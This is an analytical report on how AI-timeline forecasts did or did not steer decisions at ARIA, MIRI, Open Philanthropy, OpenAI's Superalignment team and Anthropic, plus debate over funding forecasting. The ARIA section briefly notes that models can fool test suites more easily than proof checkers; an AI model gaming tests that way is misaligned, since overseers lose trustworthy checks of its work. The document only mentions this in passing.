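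As the deadline approached, Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably choose nobody. He explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published on 28 November. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements of the tasks AI agents can complete showed the same pattern. After four or five such models in a row, he expected that ordinary progress at AI companies would soon produce many of the capabilities the grant was meant to develop. A dedicated team was therefore worth much less than it had seemed when the programme began.

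ARIA moved the £18 million to the software strand. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, she attributes the move to faster AI progress. She also reports that ARIA had lost hope of a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, so it now concentrates on making society more resilient. This second reason is political, so even a perfect capability forecast would have covered only part of the change in the programme.

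Faster progress reduced the value of training specialised models but made the software more valuable. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. People can't check code carefully at that speed, so software that can is more useful. Dalrymple also hoped AI companies would train their models with ARIA's tools, because a proof checker covers every case and is harder for a model to fool than a set of tests.

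ARIA in effect left one part of its agenda to the AI companies and spent its own money on the part that would help people check the results.

### What Phase 1 bought

ARIA had bought an option on the £18 million grant and then abandoned it. The planned £1 million for Phase 1 was less than 6 percent of the grant. (Actual spending may have been lower, since the June call says only that ARIA had funded "a handful of teams".)

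If ARIA had instead awarded the whole grant in April 2025, changed its mind in the autumn and recovered two-thirds of the money, it would have lost £6 million. Paying £1 million to avoid that loss is worthwhile if the chance of changing course is above one in six. If ARIA could have recovered nothing, the chance would only need to be above one in eighteen. The required chance is lower still if Phase 1 also improved the winning proposal.

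But ARIA designed Phase 1 to reduce the risk of a large award by giving several teams time to develop a credible research plan and an organisation secure enough to hold dangerous technology. Whether they could do this was uncertain in ways specific to the project, and someone had to do the work to find out. The news that stopped the grant came from outside the project, and ARIA would have received it without paying any of the teams.

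ARIA could therefore have skipped Phase 1, waited six months, seen the same METR results and saved up to £1 million. But if AI progress had been slower, ARIA would have had no proposals by October. Spending another six months collecting them would have used up a quarter of a two-year grant in a programme that ends in December 2027. Phase 1 was worth paying for mainly because it kept the project on schedule while ARIA watched the trend.

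Buying a forecast before April might have helped ARIA. In the survey of 421 people at the start of 2025, the median forecasts for that year's benchmark scores were mostly close to the results, so some forecasters expected about as much progress as occurred. A similar forecast could have saved ARIA the cost of Phase 1 and saved the applicants a good deal of work, since each Phase 2 proposal ran to 30 to 50 pages and needed evidence of at least £3.6 million in conditional funding from elsewhere. ARIA would still have had to judge whether higher benchmark scores meant that ordinary models would soon be able to write and verify mathematical models of a power grid.

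By the autumn, a forecast would have added little because the trend was public, and ARIA needed someone to act on it. Dalrymple says it "didn't occur to me" that the programme could leave the selection process so close to the deadline. When he mentioned that he would probably select nobody, ARIA's chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, suggested stopping immediately. Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

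In the April call, ARIA had warned that it might fund no one, but only if no proposal gave it enough confidence. The call didn't allow for outside changes that would make even a good proposal less valuable. Yet ARIA had asked applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do, and to predict how their results would improve over two years, allowing for general AI progress. ARIA could have used the same measurements itself, for example by deciding in April to reconsider the grant if ordinary models reached a stated score by September.

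In ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), the chair, Matt Clifford, writes that programme directors need the freedom to stop projects and redirect funding. Even so, the person running the project needed a colleague to point out that he could stop. A lab with a less tolerant board, or a director whose reputation depends on the project, would probably find it harder to stop.

The agency later cancelled a second planned stage, in which teams would have applied the gatekeeper to physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the programme had been designed partly around the possibility that companies wouldn't make high-risk AI openly available, and AI progress had since disproved this. Teams already at work could finish their projects, but the programme's main focus moved to cybersecurity. Dalrymple had given shorter timelines as one reason for choosing cybersecurity,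 since work on information technology can have an effect sooner.

ARIA also made it easier to change direction again. Its *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes a cybersecurity scheme in which teams work in eight-week cycles and ARIA reviews applications every quarter. ARIA can pause the scheme or close it early.

If Dalrymple's account is right, ARIA probably wouldn't have cancelled the original grant without the trend, because he says the trend was the main reason he expected to choose nobody. But the account comes from the funder, which hasn't said how good the proposals were, and weak proposals would have made it easier to cancel. The case is good evidence that tracking capabilities can change a research agenda, but weaker evidence for buying forecasts, because METR's results cost ARIA nothing and Dalrymple drew his own conclusions from them.

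### Two changes of direction at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on alignment, concentrated on agent foundations from 2013. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to new research directions that needed much more engineering.

MIRI gave timelines as a reason for changing its strategy in 2017. In that year's strategy update, it said its researchers gave a moderately higher chance to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. This affected which research could pay off in time. It also made them think AGI was more likely to resemble the machine-learning systems of the day, so the new date was useful partly for what it implied about architecture. But MIRI added that it had already been moving in this direction and was now moving faster, so without the new forecast it would probably have made much the same change more slowly.

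In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the new research had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. A better estimate of when AGI would arrive couldn't have prevented this, because the uncertainty that mattered was whether the research would succeed.

MIRI spent the next two years looking for another plan. During 2023 it decided to prioritise policy and communications over research, and it announced the change in January 2024. Its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

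MIRI gave several reasons. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected, and those staff now thought AGI might need few or no further breakthroughs. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI within ten years, with a median of nine. MIRI had also lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. Policymakers and the public, however, had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and MIRI's chief executive took part in a US Senate forum that the majority leader opened by asking everyone to estimate the probability of doom.

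MIRI's beliefs that alignment is very hard and that AGI is close both made research look less promising. A simple calculation can separate their effects, assuming that alignment research succeeds only if it is finished before AGI arrives, and that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year. The table shows the probability of finishing in time for three invented estimates of how long the research needs. The nine-year median comes from MIRI's poll, and 30 years is an example MIRI gave of a timeline that no longer seemed likely.

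| Time the research needs | AGI median 30 years away | AGI median 9 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 79% | 46% |
| 50 years | 31% | 2% |
| 200 years | 1% | Almost 0% |

Suppose the policy campaign has a 5 percent chance of success whatever the date, which fits MIRI's view that it was very unlikely to work but better than the alternatives. The date then changes the decision only in the middle row. With either median, an organisation that thinks alignment needs 10 years of research should keep doing research, and one that thinks it needs 200 years should turn to policy.

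MIRI's leaders were probably near the bottom of the table. Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should find a way to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment. Yudkowsky had already called the situation "incredibly grim" in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone with these views who learned that AGI was 30 years away would have more time for the policy campaign, but technical research wouldn't become a better plan. Colleagues who were less pessimistic about alignment may have been in the middle row, where the success of GPT-4 could have changed their minds.

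The public's reaction was probably the deciding factor. MIRI's leaders had been pessimistic about both alignment and timelines for at least a year, but they had not prioritised policy because they thought an international agreement was even less likely than a technical solution. In 2023 they changed their minds about which was less likely. A lab in a similar position would have gained more from an early forecast of how politicians would respond to AI than from another estimate of when AGI would arrive.

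One member of MIRI's staff disagreed, saying in the announcement that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. This person expected little regulatory success within one to three years and wanted MIRI to do technical work that could support safety standards. Sympathetic outsiders also wondered whether people hired for their mathematics could run a political campaign. If they couldn't, MIRI would have to recruit again, which is one of the larger costs of switching agendas late.

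### A funder's own forecast

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, when its working estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was above 10 percent. Because the arrival date affects how much a funder should spend on AI compared with other causes, and how soon, Open Philanthropy later had its own staff examine the question more carefully. The best-known result was Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a long draft report shared in September 2020.

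Cotra used comparisons with biology to make several estimates of how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of 2020. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that led to humans. The others combined the size of the brain with assumptions about how much training data a model of that size would need.

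She weighted these estimates to get one probability distribution. Then she projected how much computation the largest AI project could afford each year as chips became cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms improved. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the share of the distribution that falls within what such a project could afford by then. Her median was about 2050.

Less than two years later, in August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from roughly 15 to 35 percent. She had lowered her bar for what counted as transformative, partly because systems that automated AI research might be enough to bring about the rest of the transformation. Deep learning had also kept improving without hitting an obvious obstacle.

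This was a large revision so soon, but it would have changed few decisions. The two-agenda lab, with 2036 as its cut-off, would pick the long programme at both 15 and 35 percent, though at 35 percent the margin is less than a percentage point. In Cook and Corlouer's spending model, at medium difficulty, moving the median from 2050 to 2040 raises the best spending rate for the rest of the 2020s from about 10 percent to 12 percent of capital a year. A funder could make that adjustment in its next annual budget.

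Individual grants are hard to trace to the report, because a distribution over dates is more useful for setting an overall budget than for choosing between two research teams. Open Philanthropy already had a large AI programme by 2020, and Cotra's first estimate for 2036 was close to the one it had been using since 2016. Open Philanthropy would probably have kept supporting AI safety without the report, so the report doesn't clearly pass Brundage's test.

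The work still had some value, because before the result was known, it could have changed how a large budget was spent. If Cotra had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 2 percent, Open Philanthropy would have had reason to shift money to other causes. Her forecast ended up supporting the existing plan. Other people also used the report, and Brundage accepted that timelines research had helped to make AGI this century a respectable subject.

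Cotra later oversaw Open Philanthropy's funding for research that could clarify the risks from AI. In 2023 she led a programme that paid for better measurements of AI capabilities instead of more timing forecasts.

### The call for better benchmarks

Open Philanthropy wanted tests that would show how close AI agents were to doing consequential work in the real world. Its call for proposals, which Cotra mostly wrote, offered grants of $300,000 to $3 million. It closed the call in July 2024 after awarding $25 million.

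The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute says the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly inspired the call, and that people told the institute it had played a role in the call's conception. The tournament's forecasters expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Their disagreements about the danger from AI had little to do with benchmark scores.

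The call uses the tournament as evidence only in its footnotes. According to one footnote, sceptical and worried experts had made the same forecasts for benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU. If both groups expect the same scores, neither has to change its mind when AI systems achieve them. The footnote also cites preliminary evidence from a follow-up project that harder, more realistic tests could change people's views.

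Some experts thought AI agents would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Most existing benchmarks consisted of self-contained questions. The few that tested agents used games or simple errands on the web, so even a perfect score wouldn't have settled the dispute. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks taken from real professions, the hardest of which would take a human expert several hours or more. High scores on such tasks should worry sceptics, while low scores should reassure people who expected a catastrophe soon.

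Anyone who had followed the arguments over GPT-4 could have made this case in 2023, and several of the researchers quoted in the call had already complained about existing benchmarks. The funder would probably have issued something similar without the tournament, although the tournament gave it better evidence and may have made it act sooner. Even a small influence on a programme this size could be valuable. If the tournament raised the chance of the call by 5 percentage points, it moved an expected $1.25 million into benchmarks. The value of that influence also depends on how much more good the money did there than it would have done elsewhere.

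The institute has a stake in the claim, as its chief executive acknowledges. Open Philanthropy also gave it $100,000 through the same call to help build a benchmark of how well language models forecast. The institute says it has also influenced AI companies' safety policies and national-security officials, but that it can't share most of the details. Outsiders therefore can't check whether those decisions would have been different without its work.

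The tournament's forecasts were useful to the funder, even though a lab that used the superforecasters' numbers to choose an agenda would have planned for much slower progress than occurred. The funder used the comparison between the two groups, which showed that existing tests couldn't resolve their disagreement. It then made projects to elicit expert opinion ineligible for the new funding, and gave the tournament as an example of such a project.

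The new benchmarks did affect how governments examined AI models. Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, reports that the UK and US AI safety institutes used two of them, LAB-Bench and Cybench, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The survey of 421 forecasters later included a question on Cybench. By the end of 2025, two years after the call opened, the best score on Cybench was 82 percent, which left little room to measure further progress.

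## Forecasts and deadlines that did not steer the work

Miles Brundage wrote that knowing about AI progress in advance had helped him little, and he gave an example from OpenAI. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues there were confident that AI systems would soon get much better at handling language and generating images. They knew what OpenAI and others were working on, and their prediction was right.

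### A correct forecast without the details

Much of the work could start only once a particular system existed. Brundage and his colleagues had to analyse what it could do and what risks it created, and he thinks some of those risks were impossible to anticipate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company knows a powerful image generator will be ready in a year. One of eight equally likely kinds of misuse will turn out to be serious, and a safeguard against any one kind takes a researcher-year to build. The right safeguard is worth five researcher-years if it is ready at release and three if the company builds it afterwards. A safeguard built in advance has a seven in eight chance of being the wrong one, so the company does better to wait and see which misuse appears, for a net gain of two researcher-years. Knowing the release date doesn't change that decision. Knowing the kind of misuse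 would add another two researcher-years to the gain. The date still helps the company make sure it has people free to respond that month.

Brundage also depended on people who didn't share the forecast. AI companies had to coordinate with one another, and he had to get the attention of people who had ignored earlier projections from scaling laws. He thinks better forecasts of language and image benchmarks would have made only some of this easier. He means realistic forecasts based on surveys or trends, which leave sceptics room for doubt, not a "message from the future" that convinced everyone. By 2022 he thought existing systems were alarming enough to persuade most people, without any need to discuss the details of AGI.

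This is one person's account of policy work, where little happens until other people agree. An alignment researcher with the same forecast in 2020 could have acted on it alone, for example by studying language models before they became powerful.

### Superalignment's four years and 20 percent

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The company believed superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and it gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems. It also promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then.

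Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of compute to have it work on aligning superintelligence. This plan made chips more important to the team than they are to most alignment groups.

The forecast "could arrive this decade" was vague. It had no probability and came with a footnote about the high uncertainty over the speed of development in the next few years. But it was enough to set a deadline. The deadline was four years from July 2023, which left a margin of two and a half years before the end of 2029.

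OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. Goldman (2024) noted Bloomberg's report of 17 May 2024 that the company would fold the work into its broader research. Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team who said that it never received close to 20 percent. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned the team down.

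One of Kahn's sources said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or one or two percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. These readings give very different amounts of compute for the first year. All of them refer to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's total as it bought more chips. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that OpenAI's total compute grew by a factor of 2.5 each year.

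| Reading of the pledge, as a share of July 2023 compute | Share of total compute in year 1 | Share in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 1.3% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 1.1% |

Under the last reading, a team that received 1 percent in its first year would have had no grounds for complaint. Under any of the readings, the team would have had about 1 percent or less of the company's compute in the year of its deadline, when it would presumably have been testing its methods on the largest models. OpenAI could have promised a stated number of chip-hours each quarter, which would have been easier to enforce, and the deadline gave it a reason to do so.

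In December 2023 the team published research describing experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### Why the deadline did not protect the team

Nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI ended the project because it had changed its mind about when superintelligence would arrive. Five of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never went back to work. The sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the problems with compute had existed from the beginning.

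If the five are right, the team's resources depended on one senior person's standing, and the forecast gave his colleagues no authority after he left. Kokotajlo also worked at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, when he quit, saying he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly.

Leike put more of the blame on commercial priorities. When he resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, according to the posts quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. His on-the-record statements support the account of a shortage, although they don't include the amount of compute the team received. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs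 or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

Commercial pressure and a lack of authority are hard to separate here. A company with plenty of spare chips could have honoured the pledge even if nobody senior argued for it, but a company short of chips had to take them from another team. The benefits of research that led to the next product could be seen sooner.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead wanted safety work to involve rigorous testing and close feedback between safety research and the models under development, with less emphasis on theoretical approaches to future systems. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the idea that researchers would do better inside the wider research group, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

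Someone who expects dangerous AI soon might well prefer this approach, for the same reason the two-agenda lab picks S when early arrival is likely. That would be a reason to give the team's researchers different work, but it doesn't explain why managers had refused them chips for much of the previous ten months.

OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it would reassign them. Several safety researchers left the company instead. By August, eight more people named by Fortune (2024) had left since the two leaders resigned, including another co-founder, John Schulman. If OpenAI had later decided that the original deadline was right, it would have had to recruit much of that expertise again.

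### Accurate forecasts with no decision attached

Organisations outside AI have also collected good forecasts and then made little use of them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a company they call Firm X, where employees traded on questions such as how much of a product customers would buy. The markets' mean squared error was as much as 25 percent lower than that of the firms' own expert forecasts. Google's prices were too optimistic about Google, but such errors generally shrank over time.

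This is good evidence that employees know things their managers' forecasts leave out, but not that managers made better decisions because of the markets. A market can correctly give a project a 30 percent chance of finishing on time, but the company gains only if someone can move the launch date, add staff or cancel the project. Project leaders may not welcome a public price indicating that they will probably be late.

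American intelligence agencies tested forecasting more thoroughly. From 2011 to 2015 their research agency, IARPA, ran a tournament for research teams predicting geopolitical events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to conditions such as working alone or in groups, with or without a short course on probability, so it could show that training and teamwork improved accuracy. According to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), the project beat IARPA's control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second.

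The experiment didn't test whether officials who saw the forecasts made better decisions. IARPA needed questions that would resolve soon enough to score, and such questions may be irrelevant to any decision an official has to make that month. The agencies also ran their own prediction market on a classified network and closed it in 2020.

Sarma and colleagues think senior officials will probably have to direct staff to build forecasts into planning, because experience suggests this rarely happens by itself. They recommend treating forecasts of AGI the way military planners treat possible wars. The planners may disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they prepare responses to it anyway.

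In the two-agenda example, the value of a forecast depends heavily on whether anyone follows it. The 70 percent panel, which required two researcher-years and a three-month wait, left the lab 0.34 units better off, assuming the lab always switches to L when the panel says "late". If the managers follow only half of those "late" answers, commissioning the panel leaves the lab 0.23 units worse off, equivalent to losing a little over one researcher-year. The lab breaks even only if the managers follow at least 70 percent of them.

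A more accurate panel can partly make up for reluctant managers. If they follow half of the "late" answers, the panel must be right more than 77 percent of the time to cover its costs. But if they will never leave S, perhaps because it produces results that please customers or donors, even a perfect panel is worth nothing. The lab can't learn this from the panel's track record, so it would have to ask the managers beforehand what they would do if the panel said "late", and get an answer specific enough to hold them to.

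### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The next day, the AI Futures Project published an estimate of the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The group's model estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low.

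The delay lasts 42 days, so dangerous capabilities arrive later by only about 6 percent of that time. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and anything its staff learn before January can presumably go into the model they train then. The effect could be smaller still if the company would have waited anyway. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would naturally spend the next weeks on later stages of their training. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public deception.

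Amodei's stated reasons had little to do with when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to copy it) and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

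*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment and related projects. In six weeks, 100 people do nearly 12 researcher-years of work. If they finish something that has to be in place before the new model exists, the company benefits even if the rest of the field reaches dangerous capabilities on almost the same day as it would have without the delay. An estimate of two to three days, delivered in October, would therefore have given Anthropic no reason to cancel the delay. For this purpose, a forecast of how long the security work would take would have been more useful.

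Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's figure. Amodei was measuring the delay against Anthropic's competitive position, while the forecasters measured it against the arrival of dangerous AI. A company can give up a large part of its lead without slowing the field much. (Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, which had been on the market for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 percent that day, though the price could have risen for other reasons.)

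The estimate matters more if the purpose is to slow AI progress. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that companies had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. A few days gained from one training run add almost nothing to that.

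Amodei's November essay included a more powerful measure. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in capabilities research (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days at first. The AI Futures Project's estimates for each measure, given below, are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies keep them up throughout the takeoff.

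| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks, for full automation of AI research |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months, for full automation of AI research |

The longer waiting period delays automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

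Each day of waiting postpones superintelligence by about 2.6 days in the shorter case and 2.1 in the longer one. If the return stayed at 2.1 days for even longer waits, companies would have to wait nearly six months after each new model to postpone superintelligence by a year. If Amodei had had an estimate like this before writing the essay, he might have proposed a longer wait, or explained how a 60-day wait would contribute to a goal of one or two years.

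Anthropic could probably have obtained one. The AI Futures Project had been publishing ideas for slowing American AI development since August, when *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out its first proposals. On 18 November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimated that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Six days later, elifland and romeo (2026) found in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that such a cap was about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and thought combining the two would be best if politically feasible. A single company can't get the full effect of an industry-wide rule, but it can compare measures before choosing which to adopt and which to recommend to legislators.

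These forecasts come from one group's model. The group favours a much longer slowdown and wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Competition therefore limits how much Anthropic would slow down on its own, whatever the forecast date.

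A commenter under StanislavKrym's post defended this position with illustrative odds. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, 60 percent if a rival gets there first, and 90 percent if everyone slows down. Then Anthropic shouldn't stop alone, and stopping makes sense only if there is at least a two in three chance that the others will follow. To estimate that chance, Anthropic would need to know how rival companies and governments would respond, and it could learn some of that by asking them before January. It couldn't get the estimate from a better forecast of when dangerous capabilities will arrive.

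## What forecasts cost and who should pay for them

Most of the forecasts an alignment lab might use are free to read, including METR's time horizons, Metaculus's crowd estimates and the AI Futures Project's updates. Philanthropists pay for much of this work. In 2026, people in the effective altruism movement, which supplies a good part of the money, argued over whether to keep funding forecasting.

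### The argument over funding

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (Abramovitch, 2026) started the argument on the movement's main online forum. Marcus Abramovitch had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold for about a year, so he stood to gain status if people valued forecasting. He estimated that the movement had spent close to $100 million on forecasting, and he knew of hardly any forecast that had led to demonstrably better decisions. Other causes had results to show, such as about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation.

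He thought funders kept paying because forecasting is fun and has become part of the movement's culture. Some had defended the grants as unlikely to succeed but potentially very valuable, but he replied that a funder who makes such bets has to drop the ones that fail. He also noticed that most of the money went to platforms and tools. If forecasts were very useful, he would expect most of it to go to teams answering important questions.

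Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, began his reply by disclosing his conflict of interest. Among other concessions, he said typical experts and superforecasters had disappointed him on AI progress. But he said the institute's work had informed AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company needs as its models become more capable, and that the institute had advised senior US national-security officials. He couldn't publish most of the details, and one of his few public examples was the call for better AI benchmarks. He thought funders should compare the institute with organisations that produce measurements or policy research for everyone, such as Our World in Data and Epoch AI, because the benefits of such work are widespread and hard to trace.

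The comparison is a fair guide to what evidence to expect, but it doesn't lower the standard, since a funder could give the same money to Epoch AI. One commenter noted that almost all of Rosenberg's case concerned AI, so forecasting should compete with every other use of AI safety money. The commenter also objected that a claim to have informed a policy proves little if outsiders can't check whether the policy improved. Another suspected that the institute had made the companies' policies worse, because superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had thought AI very unlikely to cause human extinction. Rosenberg answered that the work with companies was mostly about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree.

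He also said that the institute shows its confidential cases to its funders, who can judge them. That may be enough for funders deciding whether to renew a grant, but it tells a lab nothing about whether to hire the institute. An economist who works on a platform for forecasting social-science results proposed pooling the unpublished cases, estimating what they were worth and describing them privately to an outside observer. The economist is also planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which would provide the kind of evidence both sides lacked. But such a trial needs many similar decisions, and a lab chooses an agenda only once every few years.

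### Checking the $100 million

Published grant records account for part of the total. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists the institute's largest award, which followed a $6.3 million grant from the same funder. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2026) and *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* reproduce the records for two other recipients. A commenter put the 2025 total for Open Philanthropy's Forecasting Fund at $15.9 million. The last row of the table assumes that this figure includes the institute's 2025 grant.

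| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, three years from February 2025 | $10.1 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute, three years from December 2022 | $6.3 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute, three small grants and a prize | $0.4 million |
| Metaculus, May 2022 | $5.5 million |
| Hypermind, contract for an AI forecasting tournament | $0.1 million |
| Other Forecasting Fund grants in 2025 | $5.8 million |
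| Total | $28.2 million |

The other $72 million would have to come from other years, recipients and funders. Some of it certainly exists, since Abramovitch also counted grants to Manifold and to the toolmaker Sage, but he got at least one item wrong. He wrote that the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, had received millions for research and teaching. Someone from the centre replied that it had not, and that most of its income comes from organisations that want forecasts for their own decisions. Abramovitch said he had added up figures from the funder's spreadsheets and would correct the post.

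Another commenter estimated that forecasting receives perhaps $10 million a year of AI and long-term funding, and thought even that figure required including METR and *AI 2027*. If METR's measurements count as forecasting, the field has spent more, but it can also claim some credit for ARIA's decision to cancel an £18 million grant.

Either total could be reasonable. By the rough conversion from Cook and Corlouer's spending model, even an imperfect forecast could be worth more than $250 million to the whole field, but only if it changed someone's plans. Abramovitch's complaint about results is therefore more serious than his complaint about the amount.

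Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. It still makes forecasting grants it considers key through other funds, including its transformative AI fund. Forecasters who apply to that fund will presumably have to show that they can do more good than safety researchers could with the same money.

### Researchers' time and the wait

Grant totals don't include the time of people who could be doing other work. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities on three questions about AI, including whether AGI would arrive by 2043 and whether it would arrive by 2100. One critic worried that the prize would pull people away from solving the alignment problem and into forecasting, which the critic expected to reach diminishing returns sooner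 than alignment research. The critic also suspected that the choice between alignment strategies depends mostly on whether they are technically plausible.

A reader replied that the fund might move almost all its money to AI if its probability estimates changed enough. The critic agreed that specific considerations like this probably outweigh the general argument in most cases. The same forecast could therefore be worth the fund's prize money even if it isn't worth a month of an alignment researcher's time.

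In the two-agenda example, the 70 percent panel was worth 1.02 units and cost 0.68, with the wait for the panel making up about two-fifths of that cost. If the lab gave the job to its best people, whose research would have been worth twice the average, the total cost would rise to 1.08 units, slightly more than the panel was worth.

Surveys also take up respondents' time. In early 2025, 421 people answered one yearly survey. Its organisers needed between 38 and 78 hours to set up the 2026 round, and one of them still called the decision to run it borderline. If as many people answered again and each took an hour, they would spend 421 hours on it, at least five times as long as the organisers did. Many respondents work on AI, so some of those hours would probably come out of safety research.

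### Why each lab would rather someone else paid

A published forecast is what economists call a public good, because one lab can read it without leaving less for the others. The usual problem with public goods is that everyone waits for someone else to provide them.

Suppose five labs must choose between agendas S and L with the original payoffs, but hold different beliefs about the chance of early arrival. The table shows what the 70 percent panel is worth to each lab, at five researcher-years per unit.

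| Lab's chance of early arrival | Value of the panel, in researcher-years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 30% | 4.2 |
| 40% | 5.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 0 |
| All five labs | 11.3 |

If the panel costs eight researcher-years and delays nobody, no lab will buy it alone, although the labs together would come out 3.3 researcher-years ahead. They could share the cost, but the lab at 50 percent has reason to decline. The panel is worth 9.3 researcher-years to the labs at 30 and 40 percent combined, enough for them to pay for it without help, and the lab at 50 percent could then read the result for free. If the lab at 30 percent also declines, the lab at 40 percent won't pay eight researcher-years for a panel worth 5.1 to it, and nobody gets a forecast.

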